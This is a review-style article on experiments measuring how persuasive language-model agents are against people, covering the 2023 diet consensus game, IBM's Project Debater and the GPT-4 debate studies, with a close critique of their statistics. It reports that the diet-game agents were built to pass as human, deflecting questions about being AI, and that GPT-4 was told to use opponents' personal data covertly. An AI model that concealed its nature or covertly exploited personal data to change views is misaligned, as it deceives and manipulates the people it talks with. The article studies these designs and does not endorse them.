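# Persuasion between people and language-model agents in debate and opinion-change games

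## How an opinion-change game works and how it is scored

An opinion-change game is an experiment in which players try to change each other's stated views or choices, under set rules and for points or money. Since 2023, researchers have had language models play these games alongside people. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue and answer writing, and can hold a typed conversation; ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Researchers measure how often the model changes a person's mind, how often another person does so in the same role, and sometimes how readily the model itself is persuaded.

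The interest is partly political. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Social scientists are also interested because they want to know whether a program can take a participant's place.

In most of the games, a player first states a view, perhaps by picking one of four diets or by rating agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The player then talks with someone, usually by typed message, and states the view again. A scoring rule turns the result into points or money. A player who tries to change another player's view or choice is the persuader, and the other player is the target. Some designs fix these roles in advance, while others have everybody play both at once. *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models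 in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game of the second kind, an hour-long diet game run with students.

An agent is a player run by a language model, with instructions and usually a memory of the game so far. Flamino and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could serve as confederates and surrogates. A confederate is a player whom researchers secretly plant in an experiment, and an agent in that role has to pass as an ordinary player and keep the discussion going. A surrogate takes a human participant's place to generate data. This is harder because the agent has to behave as a person would, even in how often it changes its mind.

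Designs also differ in what players learn about who or what they are talking to. Flamino and colleagues told their students about the agents only after the game. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, told quiz takers that their partner could be a human or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell their targets whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

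### Why a before-and-after difference is not enough

Suppose a hundred people rate their agreement with a policy before and after talking with a persuader, and their average rises from 40 to 52 out of 100. Another hundred people, who also start at an average of 40, spend the same quarter of an hour chatting about gardening, and their average rises to 43. Nobody tried to persuade the second group, but perhaps they thought a little more about the question the second time, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The first group would presumably have risen by about the same 3 points without the persuader, so the effect of persuasion is 12 − 3 = 9 points.

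The gardening group is a control group. Its members are comparable to the other participants but face no persuasion, and researchers subtract their change from that of the persuaded group. What the control group does affects what this comparison measures. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that both groups spent time typing to a partner. Liu and colleagues had theirs take the quiz alone, so their comparison also includes any effect of simply having a partner. Flamino and colleagues had no persuasion-free group. Their design can show whether agents convince people less often than people do, but not how many players would have switched diets without a conversation.

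The subtraction works only if the groups are comparable. The standard way to make them comparable is random assignment, in which chance decides who joins which group. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to randomly assign each person on arrival. Flamino and colleagues also describe their assignment as random, but it depended partly on turnout, because a time slot with six sign-ups became an all-human game until they had run ten such games. If busy slots attracted a different sort of student, that difference would affect the comparison between all-human and mixed games.

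Dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched targets before the final measurement, and the rate differed between groups in two of their four studies. When they recalculated the comparison under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, the AI was still more persuasive than the humans.

In preregistration, researchers file their main questions and planned analysis before they collect any data, so that they cannot later pick whichever measure came out well. All three teams did this, though a preregistration rarely covers everything in a paper. Liu and colleagues registered their five questions about who persuades whom, but their analysis of why (word choice, sentence length, displays of confidence) was exploratory and so deserves less trust.

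### Five ways to measure persuasion

The simplest measure is whether a player switches between fixed options, for example from "vegan" before the conversation to "pescatarian" after it. Switches are easy to count and hard to dispute, but counting them misses smaller changes. A player who was certain and is now wavering counts the same as one whose opinion did not change at all. Flamino and colleagues partly made up for this by asking players to rate their confidence on a four-level scale after each conversation.

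Researchers often report switches as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 targets switch after talking with a person and 20 of 100 switch after talking with an agent. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not, so the odds of switching are 50/50 = 1 for the person and 20/80 = 0.25 for the agent, and the odds ratio is 1/0.25 = 4. The probabilities are 50% and 20%, so targets who talked with a person were 2.5 times as likely to switch, not four times as likely. The two ratios are nearly equal when the event is rare (2 in 100 against 1 in 100 gives an odds ratio of 2.02 and a probability ratio of 2), and the difference grows as the event becomes more common.

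Flamino and colleagues estimated the odds that a player would switch at 0.288 for agents and 0.047 for humans, and they write that agents switched 6.1 times more often. But 6.1 is the ratio of the odds. Converted to probabilities, those odds are about 22% and 4.5%, so agents still switched more often than humans, but by a factor of about five.

A rating scale can detect smaller changes in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three 0-to-100 items before and after each conversation and reported the effect in percentage points, as the difference between persuaded and control participants on that scale. An average effect doesn't show how the change was spread across people, so a 9-point effect could mean that everyone moved 9 points or that one person in ten moved 90. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so a persuader whose targets already mostly agree will look weak.

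Ratings are also self-reported, and Liu and colleagues object that self-reported attitudes may not fully capture what drives behaviour. Targets may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. To address this second concern, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later. They found that some of the AI's effect remained, and argue that mere politeness would be unlikely to last that long. That seems right for the part that lasted, but most of the effect had gone by then, and the follow-up cannot show how much of the lost part was ever a real change of view.

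Liu and colleagues used questions with a correct answer instead of measuring attitudes. Each question had two options, and the persuader was told to steer the target to the right one (truthful persuasion) or the wrong one (deceptive persuasion). Their main measure is the compliance rate, the share of a target's answers that match what the persuader argued for. A baseline is even more important for compliance than for a rating. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader with no influence would score about 70% when arguing for the correct answer and about 30% when arguing for the wrong one. There is also more room to mislead than to help, since the solo score can rise by only about 30 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work use questions that people answering alone get right closer to 50% of the time.

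A donation measures behaviour rather than talk, because the target has to give something up. In one of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each target a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children, so a one-point effect meant one extra penny per person. They reported both the share of people who gave and the amount those people gave, since a rise in either can raise the average donation. The money was easy to part with, though, because targets had received it only minutes earlier.

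Finally, researchers can have an audience or outside panel decide the outcome, as in a formal debate, where neither speaker expects to convert the other. The wording of the question determines what the score measures. "Which side do you now support?" measures opinion change, but "Who spoke better?" measures admiration for the speech, which listeners can feel without changing their minds.

### What each reward rule invites

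People respond to what a game pays them for, and they can usually earn the money in other ways besides persuading someone. A language-model agent has no use for money, so its instructions have to give it a goal instead.

The most direct scoring rule rewards persuaders for each person they convert. The diet game gave one point for each player won over, and the quiz paid persuaders when targets picked the assigned answer. When players can choose their partners, this rule favours looking for undecided players and dropping stubborn ones. It also rewards false arguments as much as true ones. If everyone is both persuader and target, two players could take turns converting each other and collect a point each without either changing their mind, though Flamino and colleagues do not report that anyone did this.

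An opinion-change game becomes a consensus game when it also rewards players for ending in the largest group. The diet game gave three points for this, the same as for converting three players. The easiest way to earn them is to count how many players hold each opinion and switch to the most common one before time runs out, which looks the same in the data as being convinced. The instructions explicitly told agents to win the other player over or else make sure of being in a majority group, and agents with a "suggestible" personality could change their opinion for that reason alone. The rule also changes what persuaders talk about, because saying "four of us already agree" becomes more effective than any argument about nutrition.

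Paying targets for accuracy, as the quiz did, by contrast gives them a reason to weigh what the persuader says, because they lose money if they believe something false. It also tempts them to look up the answers, so Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools and threatened to exclude anyone who used them. A target who has no idea of the answer may do best by following a partner who sounds informed, in which case compliance measures trust in the source as much as the strength of the argument. Paying for accuracy also requires questions with answers that can be marked correct or incorrect, which rules out questions such as whether the state should subsidise preschools.

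Prizes for the best persuaders serve mainly to make the human participants try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues offered up to £1,000, because without a prize a win for the AI might only show that the humans were unmotivated. Large prizes also make outside help attractive, so the platform disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by another AI. When players are trying to persuade each other, ranking them also gives them a reason not to concede. In the diet game, the top two scorers in each group of six doubled their $10 fee, so a player who conceded a good point raised a rival's score.

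Under the remaining rule, the target awards the points. None of these three experiments paid anyone that way. The closest was the exit survey in the diet game, where students named the most and least convincing players, but no money depended on their answers. If it had, players would probably have flattered each other and returned favours. A persuader could score well under this rule by being pleasant to everyone without changing anyone's mind. Someone who did change minds could also score badly, since people do not always credit the person who persuaded them.

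### Two predecessors

Programs influenced people in experimental games before language models could take part. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a colouring game, each played on a network of 20 positions. Players chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' choices. The group had five minutes to make every player's colour different from their neighbours' colours, and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner.

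The game is harder than it sounds because a group can get stuck. Each player may already have the best colour given their neighbours' colours while a clash remains, and someone then has to make a locally bad choice before the group can resolve it. In most sessions, Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the people with simple bots without telling the other players, which makes the bots confederates in the sense above. The bots picked the colour that minimised clashes with their neighbours, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time.

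All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With 10% noise and the bots at the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20, and the median fell to 103.1 seconds. Of the nine combinations of noise and position, only this one differed significantly from the all-human games. That calls for some caution, especially with only 20 sessions, although an overall test across the conditions was also significant. The bots also changed how people played with other people, including on links that no bot touched. A further experiment with 340 players who knew about the bots found a similar benefit. But these bots used no language and had no opinion to promote. They influenced people by example, in a game where everybody wanted the same outcome.

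IBM's Project Debater, begun in 2012, argued in debates using four components, which Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe in *An autonomous debating system*. One searched some 400 million newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence, another held general-purpose arguments that people had written or edited, a third matched rebuttals to the opponent's speech, and the last arranged the material into speeches. The researchers thought it implausible that a single neural network could do the whole job, but language models have since done so.

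In February 2019 IBM's system debated Harish Natarajan, a former European universities champion, before a live audience in San Francisco. The motion was that the state should subsidise preschools. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute closing statement. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won because his side gained more votes. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that in 2018 the system had won one debate and nearly tied another.

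Slonim and colleagues themselves point out that the 2019 vote is a poor measure of who argued better. Before anyone spoke, 79% of the audience agreed with the machine's side and 13% were against it, so the machine could win over only 21% of the room, while Natarajan could win over 87%. The result was different on a second question, where *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) reports that the same spectators said the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge.

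In a broader test, Slonim and colleagues had paid readers rate opening speeches on 78 motions without knowing their source. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems, including a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and somewhat below human experts. Readers who saw more of a debate also rated whether Project Debater's performance was "decent", and their average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions, but this part of the test had no human debater for comparison. Slonim and colleagues concluded that humans still prevailed in debate. They attributed some of the difficulty to scoring, because a debate often lacks the definite winner that a program can train against in chess or Go.

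## Consensus games between students and GPT-4 agents, 2023

IBM's Project Debater needed four purpose-built components to argue one side of a motion, but by 2023 a general-purpose language model could argue its side with little more than a paragraph of instructions. Flamino and colleagues had such models play the diet game alongside students of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. The university approved the study in September 2023. The team first reported the results in *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024), and the journal *Scientific Reports* published a revised version in April 2025.

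Of the 251 students who signed up, 111 got a seat in a game and 97 took an active part. The team ran 37 games with six seats each. Ten games had only people, 17 had three people and three agents, and ten had only agents.

### One round, step by step

A minute before the game started, each student received a link, a username and a password. The usernames were colours, such as Plum or Sienna, so that the researchers did not have to give agents human names. A one-hour timer then started, and the player read a question asking whether a vegan, vegetarian, pescatarian or omnivorous diet is "the best compromise between nutritiousness and climate consciousness". Flamino and colleagues wanted a topic that gave people plenty to argue about but avoided the entrenched positions of party politics, which might have kept players from changing their minds at all.

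The player picked a diet, rated their confidence in it, and then saw a list of the five other players, any of whom they could invite to a private chat. If the other player accepted, both disappeared from the list and typed to each other until one of them left or the hour ran out. Afterwards, each confirmed or changed their diet, rated their own confidence again, and rated how confident their partner had seemed. Both then returned to the list and could start a chat with someone else.

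The game had no group chat or scoreboard, so a player who wanted to know which diet was ahead had to ask around and remember the answers.

When the hour ended, the students learned whether they had finished in the top two, and then filled in the exit survey. They were told only after submitting it whether any of the other players had been agents.

### How the researchers built an agent

OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 wrote the agents' messages. Whenever the program was about to ask GPT-4 for a reply, there was a 50% chance that it asked Llama 2 instead. The team did this because early agents became incoherent when they had to respond to text from the same model. They compare the problem to the "curse of recursion", in which models get worse when trained on other models' output, although no agent was trained during the game. A third model, ChatGPT, did supporting tasks such as summarising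 old conversations and judging whether a message was a goodbye.

Each agent's persona had four traits. The agent was stubborn, regular or suggestible; it wrote in lowercase, with reduced punctuation or in correct prose; and it started with one of four confidence levels and one of four diets. Of the 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 possible combinations, the team ruled out 24 as implausible, such as a stubborn agent with the lowest confidence. They used 30 personas in the mixed games and another 60 in the all-agent games. A persona could appear in more than one mixed game, but its memory started empty each time.

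At the start of a conversation, the program gave the agent instructions that included its current diet, how many of the six players it believed shared that diet, and how many it believed shared the partner's. They also included its goal (to win the partner over or end up in a majority) and directions to keep messages short and casual, avoid repeating its phrasing, and aim for agreement on one diet instead of a compromise. If the agent had already talked with this partner, the program added a summary of the earlier chat.

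After the conversation, the program gave a model the whole transcript and asked it whether the agent should now hold a different diet and how confident both players had been. Flamino and colleagues call this model a "referee" in the 2024 version. An agent "changed its mind" when the model concluded from the transcript that it had, and the program then put the new diet in the agent's instructions for the next chat.

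Much of the remaining work went into making the agents pass as human. Early agents were easy to spot because they were wordy, formal or naive, so the researchers wrote their greetings in advance and had agents and their partners tell each other their diets before arguing. When the partner was a person, the program cut a long reply into sentences and sent them as two to four messages a few seconds apart, to imitate typing. It also kept agents from admitting they were AI and changed the subject when someone asked.

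Agents also had a message budget, which capped the messages they could send and receive in one chat at 12 to 16 with another agent and 30 to 50 with a person. Agents were bad at noticing that a conversation had finished, and without a cap, two of them could go on talking for the full hour. The cap also kept people from trapping an agent in an endless chat.

### What the points rewarded

A hypothetical game shows how a player can score more by joining the largest camp than by converting someone. It starts with two pescatarians, two vegetarians, one vegan and one omnivore. The vegan wins over one of the vegetarians with a good argument. The omnivore, who has persuaded nobody, learns from a pescatarian that there are two of them and switches. The hour ends with three pescatarians, two vegans and one vegetarian. The original vegan gets one point for the convert, and the former omnivore gets three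 for finishing in the largest camp.

The former omnivore gets 3 points for joining the largest group, and the vegan gets 1 point for the only real persuasion in the game. The pescatarian who happened to be chatting with the omnivore gets the highest score, 4 points. These are 3 for being in the largest group and 1 for convincing the omnivore, who had switched only because that group was the largest.

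The vegan also can't easily catch up by persuading more people. Matching the 3-point bonus takes three converts, but if all three stay, the vegan's camp has four of the six players and earns the bonus for being the largest. A player could earn three conversion points and miss the bonus only if some of the converts later left. Persuasion therefore earns few points unless it builds a majority. The top two scorers received double pay, so a student who cared about the money had good reason to find out which camp had the majority.

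At the start of every chat, the program showed the agents a running count of who held which diet, while students had to keep track on their own.

### Who changed whose mind

After each completed conversation, the software recorded for each player whether they had switched diets.

| Game | Player who could switch | Partner | Switched | Recorded cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | Person | Person | 32 | 250 | 12.8% |
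| Mixed | Person | Person | 7 | 45 | 15.6% |
| Mixed | Person | Agent | 4 | 134 | 3.0% |
| Mixed | Agent | Person | 43 | 134 | 32.1% |
| Mixed | Agent | Agent | 38 | 148 | 25.7% |
| All agent | Agent | Agent | 114 | 572 | 19.9% |

These counts come from the journal article, which gives the total number of completed conversations as 591 in one place and 642 in another. The second is almost certainly right for the final data, and the 591 looks like a leftover from the 2024 version, where it was the total. Between the two versions, the all-agent games went from 470 recorded cases to 572, an increase of 102 cases or 51 conversations, which is exactly the gap between the two totals. Switches in those games fell from 125 to 114 even though the number of conversations rose, so the team presumably reran or recounted some of them. The counts for every conversation that involved a person are the same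 in both versions, so none of this affects the results for people.

People switched in 4 of 134 cases after talking with an agent, compared with 32 of 250 in the all-human games. In the mixed games, people switched in 7 of 45 cases after talking with another person. This comparison within the same sessions uses fewer cases, but it does not depend on which students ended up in which type of game.

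Flamino and colleagues fitted a regression model to all the cases, allowing for opinions to change more readily in some players and games than in others. It gives an odds ratio of 0.16 for switching opinion after talking with agents rather than people. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the model, runs from 0.04 to 0.47. Flamino and colleagues invert the odds ratio and write that an agent would need 6.25 times as many conversations as a person to produce the same number of switches. This again treats odds as if they were probabilities. The modelled odds of 0.12 for people and 0.02 for agents correspond to switching rates of about 11% and 2%, so an agent would need between five and six times as many conversations, or a little over four times as many going by the raw counts.

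Agents may look less persuasive than they were because people sent most of the invitations in the chats between people and agents, and people who start a conversation may be harder to persuade. In the all-human games, people who had sent the invitation switched in 9 of 123 cases (7%), compared with 23 of 127 (18%) for those who had accepted one. People sent 92 of the 134 invitations in their chats with agents, because agents waited a few minutes before inviting anyone. But correcting for this makes only a small difference. At the all-human rates, 92 inviters and 42 invitees would have produced about 14 switches, and there were 4.

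All four of those switches came from people who had approached the agent. When agents approached people, none of their 42 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is well below the 18% success rate of people who approached other people.

People persuaded agents, or at least saw them switch, in 43 cases, more than ten times as often as the reverse. This fits the overall pattern, in which agents switched roughly five times as readily as people.

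Agents switched opinions more often after talking with people than with other agents, even though they rated people as much less confident, with odds of a higher rating only about a tenth as large. This is not good evidence of open-mindedness. A sample chat between two agents, printed in Flamino and colleagues' supplement, suggests that some switches may have meant little. Sienna opens by arguing for a vegetarian diet and Plum for an omnivorous one. Within nine messages, Sienna is addressing Sienna and declining to join the vegetarian camp, while Plum has proposed the same pescatarian compromise twice in identical words, addressed to Plum. A referee would have had little basis for deciding from such a transcript which diet Sienna now favoured.

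Students' impressions of the agents fit the switching data. Students tended to rate other people as more confident than agents, with an odds ratio of 1.8, but the interval (1.03 to 2.87) barely excludes no difference. In the exit survey, 24 students from the mixed games named a person as the most convincing player and 18 (43%) named an agent. For least convincing, 11 named a person and 31 (74%) named an agent. Each student in a full mixed game could choose between three agents and two other people, so random votes would have given agents 60% of the nominations in both categories.

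Eighteen students thought an agent had argued better than anyone else in the game, but people switched diets only four times after talking with an agent, so some of those students must have been impressed by the argument without changing their diet.

### Why agents scored more points anyway

Despite this, Flamino and colleagues report that agents earned more points than people. In the 2024 version they also wrote that agents consistently took the top two places in mixed games, but the journal version omits this claim. They attribute the agents' success to productivity, since agents started conversations and stuck to the subject. They also suggest that agents often gave compelling arguments for their diets.

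The published counts do not support this very well. In the mixed games, people started more than twice as many chats with agents as agents started with people, and the arguments persuaded almost no people.

A simpler explanation is that agents often played against opponents who switched opinions easily. In the all-agent games, 60 agents produced 114 switches, so each could have earned up to 1.9 conversion points on average. In the all-human games, 52 active players produced 32 switches, or about 0.6 points each. With five other players switching so often, an agent in an all-agent game did not need to be persuasive to score. If the comparison pools players from all the games, as the journal article's wording suggests, those points count in the agents' favour. In the 2024 version, Flamino and colleagues also report that most players in all-human games finished near 0 points and a smaller group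 near 4, while in all-agent games most finished near 4 and a smaller group near 0. A player gets 4 points for one convert and a place in the largest camp.

The agents' success in the mixed games is harder to explain. If every switch had earned the partner a point, people could have collected up to 50 conversion points there (43 from agents and 7 from each other) and agents up to 42 (38 from each other and 4 from people). The majority bonus doesn't favour agents either. In the ten mixed games with all six seats filled, 21 of 30 people and 19 of 30 agents finished in a largest camp; the supplement omits the other seven mixed games from this count. Where a student was missing or inactive, agents outnumbered people and may have found it easier to form the largest camp, which could account for the top-two finishes, though this is a guess.

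### What gave the agents away

To find out how often students noticed the agents, Flamino and colleagues searched everything people typed in the mixed games for the words "bot", "AI", "ChatGPT" and "chatbot". Fourteen students had identified an agent during a conversation, which is 27% of the 51 human seats in those games, or 31% of the 45 students who took an active part. These students were in nine of the 17 games, and nobody voiced suspicion in the other eight.

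The team then read these conversations to see what had prompted each accusation. In 8 of the 21 chats between a person and an agent, the person was already suspicious and looking for bots, and often began by asking whether the other player was an AI. In the other 13, the agent's own behavior revealed that it was an AI.

Six of those 13 cases were mechanical faults. One agent was exposed because it cut off conversations abruptly when its message budget ran out, although the budget was meant to make agents seem more natural. Others greeted their partner again mid-chat or confused a follow-up conversation with an earlier one. Two answered their own messages, and one of these went on to argue against itself.

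The other seven cases involved style. In four of them, students found the messages too long, even though the agents were instructed to keep them short. Two agents repeated their own phrasing too closely, and one was too formal and later repeated its introduction. One complaint was that an agent was too lengthy and too confident, although students on average rated agents as less confident than people.

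A keyword search only finds suspicions that students expressed. A student who guessed the truth but kept quiet counts as fooled, and the exit survey had questions about convincing players, demographics and payment, but none about bots. So 14 is a minimum. However, accusations were not always correct, since one student accused another player of being a bot in an all-human game.

It is unclear whether suspicion made agents less persuasive. The researchers found no significant difference in how often people switched before and after the first accusation in each game, but they acknowledge that they had too few players to establish one. An effect is plausible, because in the group experiments behind *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a partner's expression when they judged the partner to be an AI. If students in the diet game reacted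 the same way, the agents' poor record would partly reflect who students thought they were talking to rather than the quality of the arguments.

Agents would be harder to detect now. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that later models have passed preregistered tests in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine in conversations of up to 15 minutes. Six of the 13 cases from 2023 also resulted from mechanical faults that a more careful programmer might have fixed at the time.

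### Whether agents make good confederates

Flamino and colleagues required a confederate agent to be mistaken for a person and to preserve or enhance the movement of opinion toward consensus. They conclude that their agents were not yet capable confederates, because people's opinions moved less in conversations with the agents.

The mixed groups did not get stuck, though. In the ten full games, the largest camp ended with five players three times, four once, and three six times. But agents made 81 of the 92 switches recorded in mixed games. A researcher who used these agents as confederates to study how people come to agree would have mostly observed the agents switching.

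There are also signs that the agents changed behavior the experimenter was not trying to change, which a confederate should not do. Agents used more words related to the topic than people did, and people in mixed games used more of them than people in all-human games. The paper presents this as a benefit, since it suggests that agents kept students on task. But the measure is rough. The list of 102 topic words came partly from running a keyword tool on the game's own messages, including those written by agents, and the rest were added by hand. It contains "vegan" and "emissions" but also "more", "take" and "better". The agents' instructions were also full of words like "majority" and "convince", which count as on topic.

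People also replied more slowly in games with agents. Flamino and colleagues report a median response time of 9 seconds in all-human games, 11 seconds between two people in mixed games, and 16 seconds in chats between people and agents. The 16-second figure includes the agents' own delays, but the 11-second figure comes from conversations without an agent. The researchers take this as a sign that agents affected conversations they had no part in, perhaps by making people more thoughtful or hesitant. That may be right, but the mixed games contained only 30 conversations between two people, and the significance test treated every message as independent evidence, so a few slow typists could have produced the result.

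The team also asked whether agents could replace people altogether, and here the evidence is more damaging. The most popular diet in all-human games was omnivorous, followed by pescatarian, while in all-agent games it was vegan, followed by vegetarian and pescatarian. Running only the all-agent games would therefore have given a researcher the wrong answer about which diet students would settle on.

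The paper also reports that simple classifiers could tell the types of conversation apart from features such as word counts and reply times. One classifier separated chats between two people from chats between a person and an agent with 80% accuracy. This figure is probably too high. The data included only 23 chats between two people, and the size of the test set implies that the team duplicated them to balance the classes before setting aside the test cases. The test set would then have contained copies of conversations used in training. A second classifier, which sorted conversations by whether they came from a mixed or an all-human game, did not have this problem and reached 71%, where guessing would give about 50%. Later experiments with larger groups and newer models have returned to the question of whether agents can serve as surrogates for people.

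### How far the result carries

The central finding is based on four switches of opinion, so the interval for the odds ratio is wide. It ranges from agents having about half a person's odds of persuading someone to having about one twenty-fifth. It is fairly safe to say that these agents were less persuasive than the students, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The study also used only one topic and one campus. The survey respondents were mostly men, with an average age of 23. The authors argue that young, educated players are especially good at recognising AI text, which makes them a demanding test for agents posing as humans. That seems reasonable for detection, but it doesn't show that such players are hard to persuade about food. A topic that people know or care less about might have given quite different numbers.

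The age of the models may partly explain GPT-4's performance in the diet game, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the same model did at least as well as people in a debate task, and better than them when it had personal information about its opponent. So something about the diet game, or about these particular agents, must have made GPT-4 less persuasive.

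Several features of the experiment may have made the agents less persuasive. Up to half of an agent's lines came from Llama 2. Its messages had to be short and casual, and the program released them slowly, so an agent could not use a language model's ability to produce a lot of relevant detail in seconds. The instructions ruled out compromise, which may be a poor approach to someone wavering between two similar diets. They also let an agent succeed by joining the majority, so an agent that gave in to its partner could have been following its instructions. Flamino and colleagues did not deliberately vary any of these features, so nobody can tell from their data how much effect each one had. Later contests against expert persuaders directly tested the limits on speed and length.

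The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of how persuasive the agent personas were, and it is hard to trust. Flamino and colleagues scored each type of agent on how often its partners switched or lost confidence. Agents of regular stubbornness that left out punctuation scored highest, at 71% of the maximum, while stubborn agents that left out punctuation scored zero. Each score rests on between 3 and 11 agents. A score of 71% would mean that nearly every partner either switched or lost most of their confidence. This is inconsistent with the fact that humans switched in only four of 134 cases, and with the team's finding that talking with an agent had no significant effect on people's confidence in their diet.

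## One-to-one debates, 2024 to 2026

GPT-4 changed almost nobody's diet in the student games, but it did much better in short, timed debates. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported early results from 820 people. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (May 2025), reported results from 900. Participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Each debated once, against either another participant or GPT-4.

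### Ten minutes on an assigned side

Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software assigned an opponent to everyone who was ready, drew one of 30 topics, and decided at random who would argue for the proposition and who against. Before learning their side, participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then wrote an opening argument (four minutes), a rebuttal (three) and a conclusion (three). Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent had been a person or an AI.

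The study had twelve conditions, which varied by whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw the participant's survey answers, and whether opinions on the topic were weak, medium or strong. The team ran 50 debates in each condition, 600 in total.

Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so many participants had to argue against their own view. The researchers therefore measured whether each participant moved towards the opponent's side. If someone argued for school uniforms and their agreement fell from 4 to 3, they had moved one point towards the opponent.

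Grouping topics by strength of opinion is the weakest part of the design. The groups relied on ratings from 20 online workers per topic, and the list printed with the 2024 version classes abortion and the death penalty as weak-opinion topics and school uniforms as a strong-opinion one. The groups also matched poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt. GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant on the "strong" topics, but this is weak evidence that strong opinions are harder for AI to change. How well people knew a topic seems to have mattered more. In the 2024 data, each extra point of average knowledge on a five-point scale was associated with 73% lower odds that a participant's rating would change at all.

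### What the 81.2% and the 64.4% mean

Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their survey answers had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than participants in ordinary debates between two people (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

If half of the people who debated another person ended above some point on the scale, their odds of doing so were 1. Odds 81.2% higher would be 1.812, which is a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. If only a quarter had ended above that point, the same increase in odds would raise the share to about 38%.

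Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Suppose one participant debated GPT-4 and another, with the same starting opinion, debated a person. For any point on the opinion scale, if exactly one of them ends above it, there is a 64.4% chance that it is the participant who debated GPT-4. The chance would be 50% if the opponents were equally persuasive. The figure is not the share of debates GPT-4 won or the share of participants whose minds it changed.

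The difference is modest in points on the scale, at 0.36 out of a possible four in a simpler regression. In the raw averages from the 2024 version, participants who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent, towards the side they had just argued. Those who debated GPT-4 with access to their data moved 0.14 points towards GPT-4's side. More than half of the difference therefore comes from people becoming more entrenched after debating each other. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own arguments before reading anyone else's.

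The 0.14 is also uncertain. With 150 debates and a standard deviation of 1.18, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, so GPT-4 may not have moved people toward its side at all in absolute terms. It is hard to say more without a control group that skipped the debate. The experiment does show that GPT-4 with personal data did better than a human opponent in the same position.

### Whether the personal data helped

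Without the survey answers, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a person's, but the difference was not significant (interval −16.2% to 77.3%). People who could see their opponent's answers did slightly worse than people who could not, but this difference was not significant either. They had to read and use the answers within the same few minutes, which may have been too little time to benefit from them.

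The 2025 article reported that GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time), but this result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the right figures as 48.7% higher odds, an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, and P = 0.07. It says that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped. The evidence was never strong, and moving from 0.04 to 0.07 does not change it much, but anyone who cites the study as proof that AI microtargeting works is citing a claim that the researchers have since softened.

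It is also unclear how personalisation would have worked. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to use the data "astutely" without mentioning it, and marked political orientation as important. Yet on their measures of style, GPT-4's arguments were very similar with and without the data. They suggest that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote, but they call the question open.

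Research on tailoring single messages is mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective marketing, political and health messages matched to people's psychological traits. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* notes that tailoring political messages to demographic data may add little, but suggests it could matter more in a conversation. The debate results are consistent with that suggestion but don't confirm it.

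### The people GPT-4 debated

The researchers told human debaters to be as persuasive as possible but paid them a flat $3.15 for about 16 minutes, whether or not they persuaded their opponent. The debaters had no particular training. GPT-4 did at least as well as ordinary people who had little reason to try hard, and Salvi and colleagues suggest adding experienced debaters and campaigners.

Debaters may also have argued half-heartedly for positions they did not hold. The team checked this by keeping only opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion. GPT-4 with personal data still did better, with 122.8% higher odds, but few debates remained, so the interval is wide (6.2% to 367.3%).

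GPT-4 was handicapped by instructions that limited it to one or two sentences per stage, while people wrote more. About three in four participants also correctly identified it as an AI after the debate. (When the opponent was a person, they were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing.) GPT-4 still did no worse than people, so neither short messages nor being recognised as an AI can be enough by itself to explain why the diet-game agents did so badly. Part of the difference may come from how opinion change was measured, since a shift of one point on a rating scale was enough here, while the diet game counted only switches.

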